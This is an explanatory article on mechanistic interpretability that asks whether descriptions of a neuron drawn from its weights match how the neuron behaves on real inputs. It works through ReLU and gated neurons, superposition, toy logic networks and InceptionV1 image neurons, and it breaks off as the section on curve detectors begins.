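# Reading a neuron from its weights, and whether the reading matches its behaviour on real inputs

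## What a weight reading is and what it leaves open

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or text, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes in a list of numbers (a vector) and produces a single number, its activation. The activation for a given input depends on the neuron's weights, which training adjusts. Once training ends, the weights stop changing, and anyone with a copy of the network can look at them.

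A weight reading is a description of what a neuron does that a researcher draws from its weights alone, without running any data through the network. It can be a logical rule, such as "fires when A and B are present" or "fires on A but not B", or it can link a cause to an effect, as in "detects X and promotes Y". Such readings belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the mechanisms inside trained networks. They are appealing because the weights apply to every input, whereas a list of examples covers only the inputs someone has run.

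Experiments are needed to show whether the readings match neurons' behaviour on natural images and text. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) treat any description of a network component as a hypothesis that has to predict the network's behaviour before anyone should believe it. They add that researchers have often skipped this step and presented hypotheses as conclusions.

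### One neuron and its logic

The simplest neuron in common use computes

activation = ReLU(w·x + b)

Here x is the input vector and w is the neuron's vector of input weights. The dot product w·x multiplies each entry of x by the matching entry of w and adds up the results, so it is large when x points in roughly the same direction as w. The bias b is a constant that shifts the total up or down. ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The neuron "fires" when its activation is above zero.

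Suppose the neuron has two inputs, A and B, each either 0 (absent) or 1 (present), and both weights equal 1. Changing the bias can then change the neuron's rule.

| A | B | w·x | Activation with b = −0.5 | Activation with b = −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

A neuron with weight vector w = (1, 1) fires when A or B is present if its bias is −0.5, but only when both are present if its bias is −1.5. Any bias above −1 and up to 0 gives OR, and any bias above −2 and up to −1 gives AND. At −2 or below the neuron never fires, and above 0 it always does. A researcher who looks only at w therefore cannot tell these neurons apart. With weights (1, −1) and a bias of −0.5, the neuron computes "A but not B".

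Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed in 1943 that networks of threshold units can compute logical propositions. In the 1990s, researchers working on rule extraction tried to turn the weights of trained networks into if-then rules.

The rule "A or B" omits the fact that the OR neuron produces 1.5 when both inputs are present and 0.5 when only one is, a difference that a later layer could use. More seriously, the rule "A and B" fails if A can take the value 2, because A alone then gives 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, the same activation that A and B give together when each is 1. The reading "A and B" therefore depends on both the weights and the assumption that inputs are 0 or 1.

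### Neurons in a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), converts each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between token positions, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers contain the neurons. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the vector at each position into one score for each token in the vocabulary. The model computes its probabilities for the next token from these scores, which are called logits.

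Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the vectors that pass between layers as a residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. At any point, the stream is the original token vector plus the sum of everything earlier layers have added. A neuron in an MLP layer therefore has input weights, which determine its activation, and output weights, which form a vector, w_out, that the neuron scales by its activation and adds to the stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compare a neuron to a steering vector (a vector that researchers add to the stream to change a model's behaviour) whose strength depends on the context.

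Many recent models, among them Llama, OLMo and Gemma, replace the ReLU neuron with a gated one. A gated neuron has two input vectors, the gate vector w_gate and the linear input vector w_in. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, write the vector it adds to the stream as

Swish(w_gate·x) × (w_in·x) × w_out

where Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)), a smooth relative of ReLU. (Gemma uses a similar curve, GELU, in its place.) The activation is the product of the first two factors. If w_gate·x is 3, Swish gives about 2.86; a w_in·x of 2 then makes the activation about 5.7, and a w_in·x of −2 makes it about −5.7.

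The product looks like an AND, since both dot products have to be well away from zero for the activation to be large. But an AND neuron built from ReLU can only add its output vector or add nothing, while a gated neuron can also subtract it. Because Swish dips slightly below zero for negative inputs, all four sign combinations of the two dot products produce some output. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) also notes that flipping the signs of both w_in and w_out leaves the neuron's contribution unchanged. The sign of the activation therefore depends on an arbitrary choice and has no meaning by itself, so a reading has to take the input and output vectors together.

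### How directions get their names

Unlike the inputs to the two-input neuron, the entries of a residual stream don't come with names. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, and rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, and the model would behave identically but have different numbers in every slot. A weight of 0.3 on the 200th entry therefore means nothing to a human reader. The direction of the whole weight vector might mean something, and researchers have several ways to name it.

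In networks where one layer feeds directly into the next, researchers usually interpret a neuron's weights by starting from earlier units they have already labelled. If earlier work has shown that one unit responds to wheels and another to windows, a neuron with large positive weights from both is a candidate car detector. Any errors in the earlier labels carry over to this reading.

In a language model, a researcher can compare a neuron's vectors with the vectors of tokens. The dot product of w_out with a token's column of the unembedding matrix is how much one unit of activation directly raises that token's logit, leaving aside the final normalisation. If the tokens with the highest values are "review", "reviews" and "reviewed", the researcher calls the output direction "review". The same comparison works for the neuron's input vectors. Gerstner and Schütze use a running example in which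 w_in and w_out both correspond to "review" and w_gate corresponds to "the next token is a verb". On this reading, the neuron strengthens the model's existing leaning for or against "review" when a verb is expected next.

The token comparison skips every layer between the neuron and the output. A newer tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, is meant to account for those layers. It uses Jacobians, which are matrices that record how small changes at one layer affect the values at later layers. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) for October, the lens averages these matrices over a large number of token positions. The names it gives therefore depend partly on the text used, so a description that relies on them is not a weight reading in the strict sense.

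A third approach is to compute the connections between units. Because each layer's output is added to the stream, any earlier unit has a direct linear connection to any later one, regardless of the layers between them. Elhage and colleagues call this connection a virtual weight and compute it by multiplying the output weights of the earlier layer by the input weights of the later one. For example, in a three-dimensional stream, an early neuron might have output weights (1, 0, 2) and a later ReLU neuron might have input weights (0.5, 3, 1). The virtual weight is 0.5 + 0 + 2 = 2.5, so each unit of activation in the first neuron adds 2.5 to the sum inside the second, up to a rescaling described below. If the first neuron's name is trustworthy, we can use it as part of our reading of the second.

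The same multiplication can connect tokens to tokens. In a transformer with no layers, multiplying the embedding matrix by the unembedding matrix gives a table of how much each token raises the score of each possible next token. The best such table approximates how often one token follows another. Elhage and colleagues report that this direct path remains in larger models and often helps with pairs that no general grammatical rule covers, such as "Barack" and "Obama". Both ends of the connection are tokens, so they already have names.

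Researchers can also learn something from a neuron's weights without naming any direction. Gerstner and Schütze measured the angle between the input and output weights of neurons in 12 models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Some neurons add more of the direction they detect, which they call enrichment, and others remove it, which they call depletion. Enrichment neurons dominate the early-middle layers of all 12 models, and later layers lean towards depletion. Elhage and colleagues had already noticed neurons with nearly opposite input and output weights and guessed that these neurons clear old information out of the stream. This kind of reading shows how a neuron's output relates to its input, but not what either of them means.

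### Where a reading and an activation can part

The weights and the input together determine a neuron's activation exactly, apart from rounding. So when a weight reading predicts that a neuron will fire and it doesn't, the error comes from the names the reader gave to directions, the reader's assumptions about which inputs occur, or terms that the reading left out.

A neuron named after one token can respond to many vectors that have little to do with that token, because half of all directions in the space have a positive dot product with any given weight vector w. The match between a vector and its name is also often modest. Gerstner and Schütze count two directions as clearly related when their cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones) exceeds 0.5, a cutoff they call permissive. At a cosine of 0.5, the angle is 60 degrees and three quarters of the vector's squared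 length is perpendicular to the named direction.

A direction may also not have a single meaning. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one steering vector that pushes a language model towards four different tasks, depending only on the vector's length. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steer towards their own task but, when added together, steer towards something unrelated. Hewitt searched specifically for vectors that behave this way, and grants that ordinary linear methods work surprisingly well. Still, the results count against assuming that a direction's label holds at every strength and in every combination.

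The input distribution, meaning how often each input and each combination of features occurs, can make a correct rule look wrong or a wrong one look right. For the earlier neurons with weights (1, 1), if A and B always occur together in the data, the AND neuron and the OR neuron fire on exactly the same inputs, so observing when they fire cannot distinguish the two rules. If A and B never occur together, the AND neuron never fires, and the OR neuron behaves just like a detector of "exactly one of the two". The weights give the neuron's response to every case, but describing what it does in practice also requires knowing how often each case occurs.

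A reading leaves out most of the terms in a neuron's sum, because it names only a handful of large weights and a residual stream can have tens of thousands of dimensions. Suppose a neuron is named for its one weight of 1 but also has a thousand unnamed weights of 0.02. If a hundred of the minor inputs are present at strength 1, they contribute 2 to the sum, twice as much as the named one. Readers also drop the bias and layer normalisation, the step that rescales the stream before each layer uses it. Elhage and colleagues set normalisation aside because it can be folded into the neighbouring weights "up to a variable scaling". That is reasonable for their purposes, but the scaling varies with everything else in the stream. If other features make the stream's norm larger, normalisation might shrink A and B from 1 to 0.7. The AND neuron, with its bias of −1.5, then gets a sum of 1.4 − 1.5 and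 does not activate, even though both A and B are present.

### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

Superposition is the cause of mismatch that has received the most attention. In this literature, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in a vector space. In superposition, the network represents more features than the space has dimensions, using directions that overlap slightly. Networks are under pressure to do this because far more neurons write to the residual stream than it has dimensions to keep their outputs separate. Elhage and colleagues note that a typical MLP layer has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the number of neurons that have written to the stream is about 100 times its number of dimensions.

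Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed the effect in networks small enough to check. They trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and did not represent the rest. When each feature was rare, it represented more than two, in directions that were not all at right angles. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes a common arrangement, a pentagon with 72 or 144 degrees between any two features.

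In the pentagon, where each vector has length 1, a feature that is fully present also registers at 0.31 on each of its two neighbours and at −0.81 on the other two features. ReLU removes the negative values and a bias of −0.31 removes the false 0.31, which is why Elhage and colleagues stress that a negative bias lets a network discard small amounts of noise. But if both neighbours of an absent feature are present, their overlaps add up to 0.62, the bias no longer cancels them, and the network's output includes the absent feature. The scheme works only as long as such coincidences are rare. Overlap also affects virtual weights. Some of these exist only because features share dimensions, and they don't help the model's predictions. Olah and colleagues call them interference weights.

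A polysemantic neuron responds to several inputs that seem unrelated. One well-known example, from an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition offers an explanation. If a layer has fewer neurons than features, some neurons must represent several features, and the network loses little by pairing features that rarely occur together. For about a decade, polysemanticity seemed a serious obstacle to reading neurons at all, and much of the field moved to sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that re-express a layer's activations using a larger set of units, with few active at once.

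That consensus was challenged in 2026. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons provide as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoders do. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, went further, arguing that superposition was the wrong explanation for the classic cases. Cammarata argued that most neurons that look polysemantic started with one function and took on related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, point out that the label "polysemantic" depends on what one counts as a single concept.

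A one-line rule fails on a polysemantic neuron whatever the cause, but the cause affects how easily a reader can find what the rule omits. If Cammarata is right, the missing items are mostly related to those already in the rule, and a patient reader could find them by following the connections. If features share a neuron only because they rarely occur together, knowing one gives no clue to the others.

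### Firing, writing and use

"What does this neuron do?" combines three questions: what makes the neuron fire, what it writes to the residual stream, and what part of that output the rest of the network uses. The answers depend on different weights, and evidence for one answer is not evidence for another.

A neuron's input weights, its bias and the input distribution determine when it fires. The standard evidence for when it fires is a list of top-activating examples, the inputs in some dataset on which its activation is largest. Gerstner and Schütze think this is probably the most common kind of neuron analysis. Sharkey and colleagues object that such examples show only a correlation, and that people can find a plausible theme in the top examples for randomly chosen directions.

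What the neuron writes is simpler, since it is always a multiple of one fixed vector, w_out. It can also look tidier than the firing pattern. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) started from the observation that neurons fire on unrelated inputs and asked how often a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts to the stream at the same time. In their samples, this happened in about 1 percent of cases or fewer. A neuron can therefore be polysemantic in what it fires on and still rarely write two unrelated concepts at once.

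Other units' weights determine whether anything downstream uses the neuron's contribution. Say a neuron fires on "Paris" and writes a vector that raises the logit of "France" by 3, and a depletion neuron two layers later lowers it by 3. Reading the first neuron as "detects Paris, promotes France" is right about its input and output, but the model's prediction is the same as if the neuron did not exist. Sharkey and colleagues separate a component's direct effect, which the token comparison measures, from its indirect effects through later layers, which the comparison misses. To capture the indirect effects, researchers ablate the neuron, for example by setting its activation to zero, and see what changes. However, ablation may put the network in a state that never occurred in training, which can make it behave oddly.

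Weights can also help with the third question. A note by Goel, Kauvar and Turner in the May issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model's behaviour. But how much the model depends on a neuron also varies from token to token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured the share of its neurons a model must keep on each token for its loss (a measure of how wrong its predictions are) to rise by no more than 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, although the largest needed about twenty times as many neurons. On a typical token, most of the neurons in these models could be removed with little increase in loss, including some whose weight readings are accurate.

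## Small networks whose logic is known in advance

The easiest place to test a weight reading is a neuron that someone built by hand, because its rule is not in doubt. Take

activation = ReLU(A + B − 1)

where A and B are again 0 or 1. The neuron produces 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise, so "A and B" is the correct reading of its weights. What an observer of its activations would conclude depends on the input distribution:

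- If A and B never occur together, the neuron never fires, and the observer would call it dead.
- If A occurs only together with B, the neuron fires exactly when A is present. On this data, nothing distinguishes it from a plain A detector.
- If A and B occur independently, each on 10 percent of inputs, the neuron fires on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent of inputs, and every firing is a true case of "A and B".

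The reading is correct for all three datasets. In the second, though, "detects A" describes the neuron equally well, and only data in which A occurs without B could show that this description is wrong.

### Adding ten small weights

Real neurons have far more than two inputs. Suppose this one also has ten other input features, unrelated to A, B or one another, each with a weight of 0.4 and present on 2 percent of inputs. These weights might be useful, or they might be interference weights like those in the toy model of Olah and colleagues. If k of the ten features are present, the activation is ReLU(A + B + 0.4k − 1). Someone reading the weights would probably still describe the neuron as "A and B", since those two weights are two and a half times as large as any other.

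All ten extra features are absent on 81.7 percent of inputs (0.98^10), so at least one is present on 18.3 percent. Three or more are present on 0.086 percent. A and B are still independent, and each is present on 10 percent of inputs.

| Of A and B, present | Share of inputs | Extra features needed to fire | Chance of having them | Share of inputs on which the neuron fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
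| Both | 1% | None | 100% | 1.00% |
| Exactly one | 18% | At least 1 | 18.3% | 3.29% |
| Neither | 81% | At least 3 | 0.086% | 0.07% |
| Total | 100% | | | 4.36% |

The neuron now fires on about 4.4 percent of inputs, and only 23 percent of those firings (1.00/4.36) are true cases of "A and B". Nearly all the false firings come from inputs with just one of the two. Such inputs are 18 times as common as inputs with both, and their sum is already exactly zero, so a single extra feature is enough to make the neuron fire.

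A list of top-activating examples would not reveal the false firings. True cases give an activation of at least 1, while about nine in ten false firings give exactly 0.4. In a million inputs the neuron fires about 43,600 times, and 77 percent of those firings are false, but the hundred largest activations will usually all come from inputs with both A and B. Each of those hundred inputs also contains two or more of the extra features, but the combination varies, so a person reading the list would see A and B as the only common theme. The examples would seem to confirm that the neuron fires only when both are present.

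An activation of 0.4 is too small to matter if activations below 0.9 have no effect on a later neuron, because more than 98 percent of the remaining firings are then true. But a transformer neuron adds its output vector to the residual stream in proportion to its activation, with no such cutoff. Weighted by activation, the false firings make up about 57 percent of this neuron's total output.

The bias matters a great deal here too. Moving it from −1 to −1.5 raises the true share of firings from 23 to 77 percent without touching a single input weight. And with the original bias, the true share depends on how common A and B are:

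| Frequency of A and of B | Neuron fires on | True share of firings |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.46% of inputs | 2% |
| 10% | 4.4% of inputs | 23% |
| 30% | 16.7% of inputs | 54% |

So two researchers with the same weights and different datasets could measure the same reading and disagree about whether it is mostly right.

*Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026) describes networks compiled directly from logical circuits, with a proof that each part computes its rule exactly when every input is 0 or 1. The paper gives the network no logical interpretation for any other inputs.

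### Formulas recovered from trained weights

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained small networks on logical formulas they had chosen, then tried to read the formulas back from the weights, in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*. Their first network has 16 inputs, one layer of 16 ReLU neurons and a single output. They grouped the 16 input variables into eight random pairs, and the formula is true if both variables in at least one pair are present, as in (x3 and x11) or (x9 and x13) or .... They trained the network on 30,000 random inputs, each with two to six variables present.

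Training by gradient descent spread each pair over several neurons, although 16 neurons were enough to give each of the eight pairs its own. Adler and colleagues call this arrangement feature channel coding. A pair's code is the set of neurons that have positive weights from both its members and a positive output weight. For x3 and x11, the code consists of neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15. Each has a negative bias and computes a soft version of AND, ReLU(x3 + x11 − b), where b need not be 1.

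Neuron 4 belongs to the codes of four pairs, so it has positive weights from eight variables. It responds about as strongly to x3 with x4, which come from different pairs and leave the formula false, as to x3 with x11. If the weights were equal, any two of the eight variables would make it fire, but only four of those 28 combinations appear in the formula. "x3 and x11" would therefore be a bad reading of neuron 4, and "at least two of these eight" a much better one.

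The network still gets the right answer, because x3 and x11 share six neurons while x3 and x4 share only two. Neurons with negative output weights offset the effect of such smaller overlaps. Neuron 3, for example, has positive weights from both x3 and x4, so it fires when they occur together and pushes the output towards "false". Its weights from x3 and x11 have opposite signs and largely cancel.

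Adler and colleagues checked the reading using only the first-layer weights. They matched each variable with the one whose weights, taken as absolute values, correlated most closely with its own. They repeated this for networks and training sets of several sizes, with ten random formulas for each. The procedure almost always recovered the entire formula when the network had enough training data to do well on new inputs.

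That is strong evidence that the formula is in the weights, but the test could be passed without a correct rule for neuron 4 or any other single neuron. The procedure also depended on knowing that the formula was made of pairs. A companion measurement is more relevant to reading individual neurons. Over ten training runs, the neurons with positive output weights had an average bias of −0.61 when the task used AND and 0.008 when it was a plain OR of all the variables. Trained biases therefore differ between the two rules as the arithmetic predicts, although those for AND tend to be somewhat weaker than in theory.

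Knowing the task can also lead a reader to mislabel neurons. Adler and colleagues trained a network on a formula of the opposite form, an AND of eight ORs, and expected to find OR neurons in the first layer. Instead, most of the neurons fired when both members of a pair were absent, and pushed the output towards "false". The network had learned "there is no pair with both members absent", which is logically equivalent to the formula but requires different neurons.

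All of this relies on named inputs. The entries of a residual stream have no names, so Adler and colleagues imitated one by mixing the inputs with a fixed matrix before the first layer. The weights then looked random. One neuron's two largest weights were in slots 2 and 15, yet the neuron belonged to the codes for (x2 and x12) and (x0 and x9). Multiplying the weights by the mixing matrix made the codes visible again. For deeper layers, where a ReLU separates one mixture from the next, Adler and colleagues outline a strategy but do not have a working method.

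Reading only the largest weights can miss some of a network's codes. Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, trained similar networks on four-variable clauses and, in one example, kept only the largest quarter of the first-layer weights. Some of the codes disappeared, and accuracy fell from 0.978 to 0.725. They then reset the remaining weights to their starting values and retrained them. Accuracy rose to 0.963, but the network had a quite different set of codes. So a reading of a neuron in one network may not apply to another network, even if both have the same task and nearly the same accuracy.

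### Codes checked against activations

Adler and colleagues also tested whether codes found in the weights could explain activations on particular inputs. They used a network of 128 neurons trained on a very simple vision task, deciding whether a row of 128 zeros and ones contains four consecutive ones. Most of the neurons with positive output weights had blocks of four positive weights separated by negative weights. On average, about 13 neurons coded for each possible position of the four ones. All these coding neurons had a negative bias, as a neuron computing AND should.

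They then wrote a simple decoder that looks at the activations of these neurons and reports a match at some position when all the neurons in that position's code are active enough. Over 50 training runs, each tested on 2,000 inputs, the results were:

| | Network | Decoder built from the codes |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | 0.71% | 6.82% |
| False negatives | 1.65% | 7.66% |
| Exact positions all correct | Not part of its task | 82.63% |

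The decoder makes several times as many errors as the network, but it uses no neurons with negative output weights. It also locates the matches, even though the network was trained only to detect whether there was one. Some of its errors are partly correct answers, such as finding two of three overlapping matches.

However, the input distribution suited the codes. Every row that contained ones had exactly six, all within a stretch of eight positions. A neuron with blocks of positive weights at positions 10 and 90 would never receive ones at both places, so those parts of its code could not interfere. If ones could appear anywhere in the row, four of them scattered over different blocks could produce the same sum as four in one block. The 83 percent figure does not measure how well the codes would work on such rows.

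### Where the codes run out

Adler and colleagues tested the limits of the scheme by adding clauses (ANDs of four variables each) to the formula while keeping the network's size fixed. They used 32 variables, 2 to 64 clauses, and networks of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. At all three sizes, training error began to rise when the number of clauses reached roughly the number of neurons.

A count of the available weights explains why. To code for a clause, a neuron needs positive weights from all four of its variables. About half the neurons have positive output weights, and about half of each one's input weights are positive. If they were all positive, the neuron could not tell four variables from one clause apart from four variables scattered over several. With j neurons and ℓ inputs, that leaves

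j/2 × ℓ/2 = jℓ/4

usable positive weights. Each match takes four of them, so k clauses can have about jℓ/(16k) coding neurons each. For 32 neurons, 32 inputs and 32 clauses the formula gives 2, and the trained networks averaged almost exactly 2. Errors appeared once the average dropped below a threshold somewhere between 1.5 and 2. Adler and colleagues found no sign that the networks had any other method to fall back on.

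The weights get harder to read before the network fails completely. With four clauses and 64 neurons, each clause had 14 coding neurons, where random signs would have produced about two. With 64 clauses, the all-positive pattern was only about 1.7 to 2 times as common as in random matrices, so chance alone would account for half or more of the matches a reader found. The biases also become less informative. Beyond 15 to 20 clauses, a growing share of the neurons with positive output weights had positive biases. Adler and colleagues suspect that in these neurons a negative weight from one of a clause's four variables serves the purpose that the bias served with fewer clauses.

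Adler and colleagues' networks show that neurons become polysemantic even when there are enough for each clause to have its own. Adler and colleagues explain that many more arrangements of weights solve the task with overlapping codes than with one neuron per clause, so gradient descent is more likely to find an overlapping code. The results do not settle whether trained networks compute in superposition, which means computing more features than they have neurons. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that these networks don't really do so, since errors begin at about the point where superposition would begin. Networks trained on two-variable clauses can handle many more clauses.

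### The theory of computing many ANDs with few neurons

In theory, a layer can compute far more ANDs than it has neurons. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, studied a task they call Universal AND: given m features, compute the AND of every pair. The obvious solution uses one neuron per pair, which for 1,000 features means 499,500 neurons. Their alternative connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1. The sum inside a neuron that reads both A and B is then

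(A + B − 1) + (the number of other features in its subset that are present)

The first part is the AND neuron from the start of this section, and the second part is interference. The neuron fires whenever at least two features in its subset are present. To check whether A and B are both present, one averages the activations of all neurons whose subsets include both.

In a network with 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, where each neuron reads each feature with a probability of 5 percent, about 25 neurons read both feature A and feature B. If A and B are the only features present, all 25 produce 1, so their average is 1. If A and another feature C are the only ones present, just one or two of the 25 also read C, and the average is about 0.05. The rule "A and B" therefore describes the group's average but no single neuron in it, because each neuron reads about 50 features and responds to any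 of roughly 1,200 pairs.

This works only if few features are present at once. If A is present, B is absent and 20 other features are present, each of the 25 neurons reads one of those 20 on average. The group's average is then about 1, the same as when A and B are both present. Hänni and colleagues list this sparsity assumption as a limitation and consider it an open question whether a large fraction of features in real networks are sparse. They also assume that features are binary.

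Their theorem shows that the number of neurons needed grows only as a power of log m, so for large m it is far smaller than the number of pairs of features. But the proof uses a width proportional to log^8 m / ε², where ε is the permitted error. For 1,000 features, log^8 m (with natural logarithms) is about five million, ten times the number of pairs. Unless the constant of proportionality is small, the theorem doesn't guarantee that fewer neurons than pairs will suffice at that size, though a particular network may need fewer neurons than the proof uses.

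They also proved that a wide enough layer with random weights and no bias already makes every pairwise AND readable. To read the AND of a given pair, a researcher adds up the activations of neurons whose weights from the two inputs have the same sign and subtracts those of neurons whose weights have opposite signs, with suitable scaling. A researcher can therefore find "A and B" in a layer that has never been trained, which should worry anyone who looks for logic in trained networks. This is why Adler and colleagues' comparison with random matrices matters, and why Hänni and colleagues warn that being able to read a concept from a layer is weak evidence that the model uses it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, draws the same distinction and adds that proving suitable weights exist does not guarantee that gradient training will find them.

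### Whether training finds these solutions

Results from trained networks have so far been mixed. Hand-built constructions in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024), an earlier paper by Adler and Shavit, compute a number of pairwise ANDs that grows nearly as the square of the number of neurons. *Compressed Computation* (2025) trained networks on the Universal AND task, and they learned dense circuits, unlike the sparse random connections of the theory.

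A related toy model has one hidden layer that must compute more ReLU functions than it has neurons. Researchers first took it for an example of computation in superposition, but later work in 2025 showed that it was not one. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) returned to the model and changed the training penalty from the square of the error to its fourth power. An error of 0.1 is penalised a hundredth as much as an error of 1 under the square, but only a ten-thousandth as much under the fourth power, so a little interference on many features adds much less to the loss. Under the new penalty, the network gave each feature a sparse binary codeword over the neurons, much like the codes that Adler and colleagues found. Networks built from hand-designed codewords had a loss only 1.1 to 1.2 times that of the trained network, which is good evidence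 that the description captures most of what the network does.

Researchers also disagree about which toy models count as having learned computation in superposition through training. The L⁴ paper holds that there were none before 2026, while *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* counts the small network that Elhage and colleagues trained to compute absolute values in 2022. The clearest new case needed an unusual penalty that is not used to train language models.

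### Linsefors's argument about transformers

In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (November 2026) argues that a typical transformer uses something like superposition in its residual stream but not in its MLP neurons. The claim applies to well-trained models close to full capacity, because superposition is unnecessary anywhere in a model with spare capacity. Linsefors gives four reasons for the claim.

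The first is noise, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. An earlier post by Linsefors and Lucius Bushnaq, *circuits in superposition 2 now with less wrong math*, examined how to pack many small multi-layer networks into one larger network too narrow to hold them side by side. Computing in superposition over several layers added noise beyond that from storing features, and keeping this noise below the signal limited how much computation would fit. Similarly, Kong and colleagues found that reducing interference between features improved performance in networks with a fixed number of parameters, as summarised in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026).

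Second, the residual stream needs much more compression, because far more neurons write to it than it has dimensions.

Third, Linsefors thinks that correcting the errors is probably not worthwhile. It doubles the depth of Hänni and colleagues' construction for deep networks, where every other layer only cleans up interference. But Hänni and colleagues see weak evidence of an error-correcting mechanism in experiments by Heimersheim and Mendel on GPT-2 small, an early language model, in which small changes to an activation vector barely affected the output.

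The fourth reason is an empirical result from VPD, a Goodfire method that splits a model's weights into subcomponents. VPD finds fewer active subcomponents in the MLP layers than there are neurons. If each subcomponent corresponds to one piece of computation, there are enough neurons for each piece to have its own. This is the most direct evidence of the four, but it depends on VPD finding all the subcomponents and not merging several into one.

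Even if Linsefors is right, a neuron's largest weights could still give a poor account of when it fires. The 16-neuron network of Adler and colleagues had polysemantic neurons even though it had no shortage of space. A neuron that computes only "A and B" would still read its inputs from a crowded residual stream. Any feature whose direction has a dot product of 0.4 with the neuron's input weights affects it exactly as the ten extra features did in the worked example, and can make it fire when A is present but B is not.

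## Curve, car and dog neurons in the image model InceptionV1

InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers introduced in 2014, was the first trained network whose weights researchers read at length. It sorts photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, into 1,000 categories, more than a hundred of them dog breeds. A group at OpenAI that included Chris Olah and Nick Cammarata spent several years examining its neurons and published the results in the online journal *Distill*. Adler and colleagues could check their readings against formulas they had chosen themselves, but nobody had chosen the rules InceptionV1 would learn, so the OpenAI group had to find other tests.

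### Reading a grid of weights

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network. Each neuron takes its input from a small patch of the layer below, and the network applies the same weights at every position in the image, so one neuron produces a map of activations. Its weights from one earlier neuron form a grid, for example 5 × 5, with one weight for each position in the patch. A positive weight at the top left means the later neuron's sum goes up when the earlier neuron fires at the top left. If researchers have already named the feature that the earlier neuron detects, they can read the grid as a rule about where in the patch that feature should be.

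*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a car neuron in layer 4c, a little past the middle of the network. Windows excite it at the top of its patch, and wheels excite it at the bottom.

A simplified version of the neuron has two 3 × 3 grids of weights and a bias of −2. The weights from a window detector are 1 in the top row, 0 in the middle row and −1 in the bottom row. The weights from a wheel detector are the reverse.

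| Patch | Sum before the bias | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Car: one window above, two wheels below | 3 | 1 |
| The same car upside down | −3 | 0 |
| Bicycle: two wheels below | 2 | 0 |
| House: three windows above | 3 | 1 |

The two grids look like a template for a car, and the neuron rejects the bicycle and the upside-down car. But three house windows in a row activate it exactly as much as a car does, so whether "car detector" is a good description depends on how many such houses the photographs contain.

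The published grids also leave out a step. Many InceptionV1 neurons receive their input through a bottleneck, a small set of intermediate units with their own ReLU. Olah and colleagues display the product of the weights on either side of the bottleneck, and they acknowledge that this ignores the ReLU. Suppose an intermediate unit computes ReLU(P − Q) and passes the result on with a weight of 1. The multiplied weights are 1 from P and −1 from Q, so Q seems always to inhibit the later neuron. But when P is absent, the intermediate unit outputs zero with or without Q, so Q has no effect.

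Some of the rules that the researchers read from the weights were elaborate. InceptionV1 has separate neurons for dog heads that face left and dog heads that face right. The two pathways run side by side over three layers and inhibit each other, and later neurons respond to either one. Olah and colleagues call this "unioning over cases" and note that the mutual inhibition makes it a little like an exclusive or. In the neurons for a head with a neck, the weights from the head detectors are positive only on the side where the head should be. Removing the neuron for a right-facing head and neck makes the network misclassify animals that face right, which supports this reading of the weights.

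### Ten neurons for curves

The group studied one simpler feature much more thoroughly. *Curve Detectors* (2020), by Cammarata and colleagues, describes ten neurons in the early layer 3b that respond to curved lines and edges. Each responds most strongly to curves at a different orientation, with a radius of around 60 pixels.

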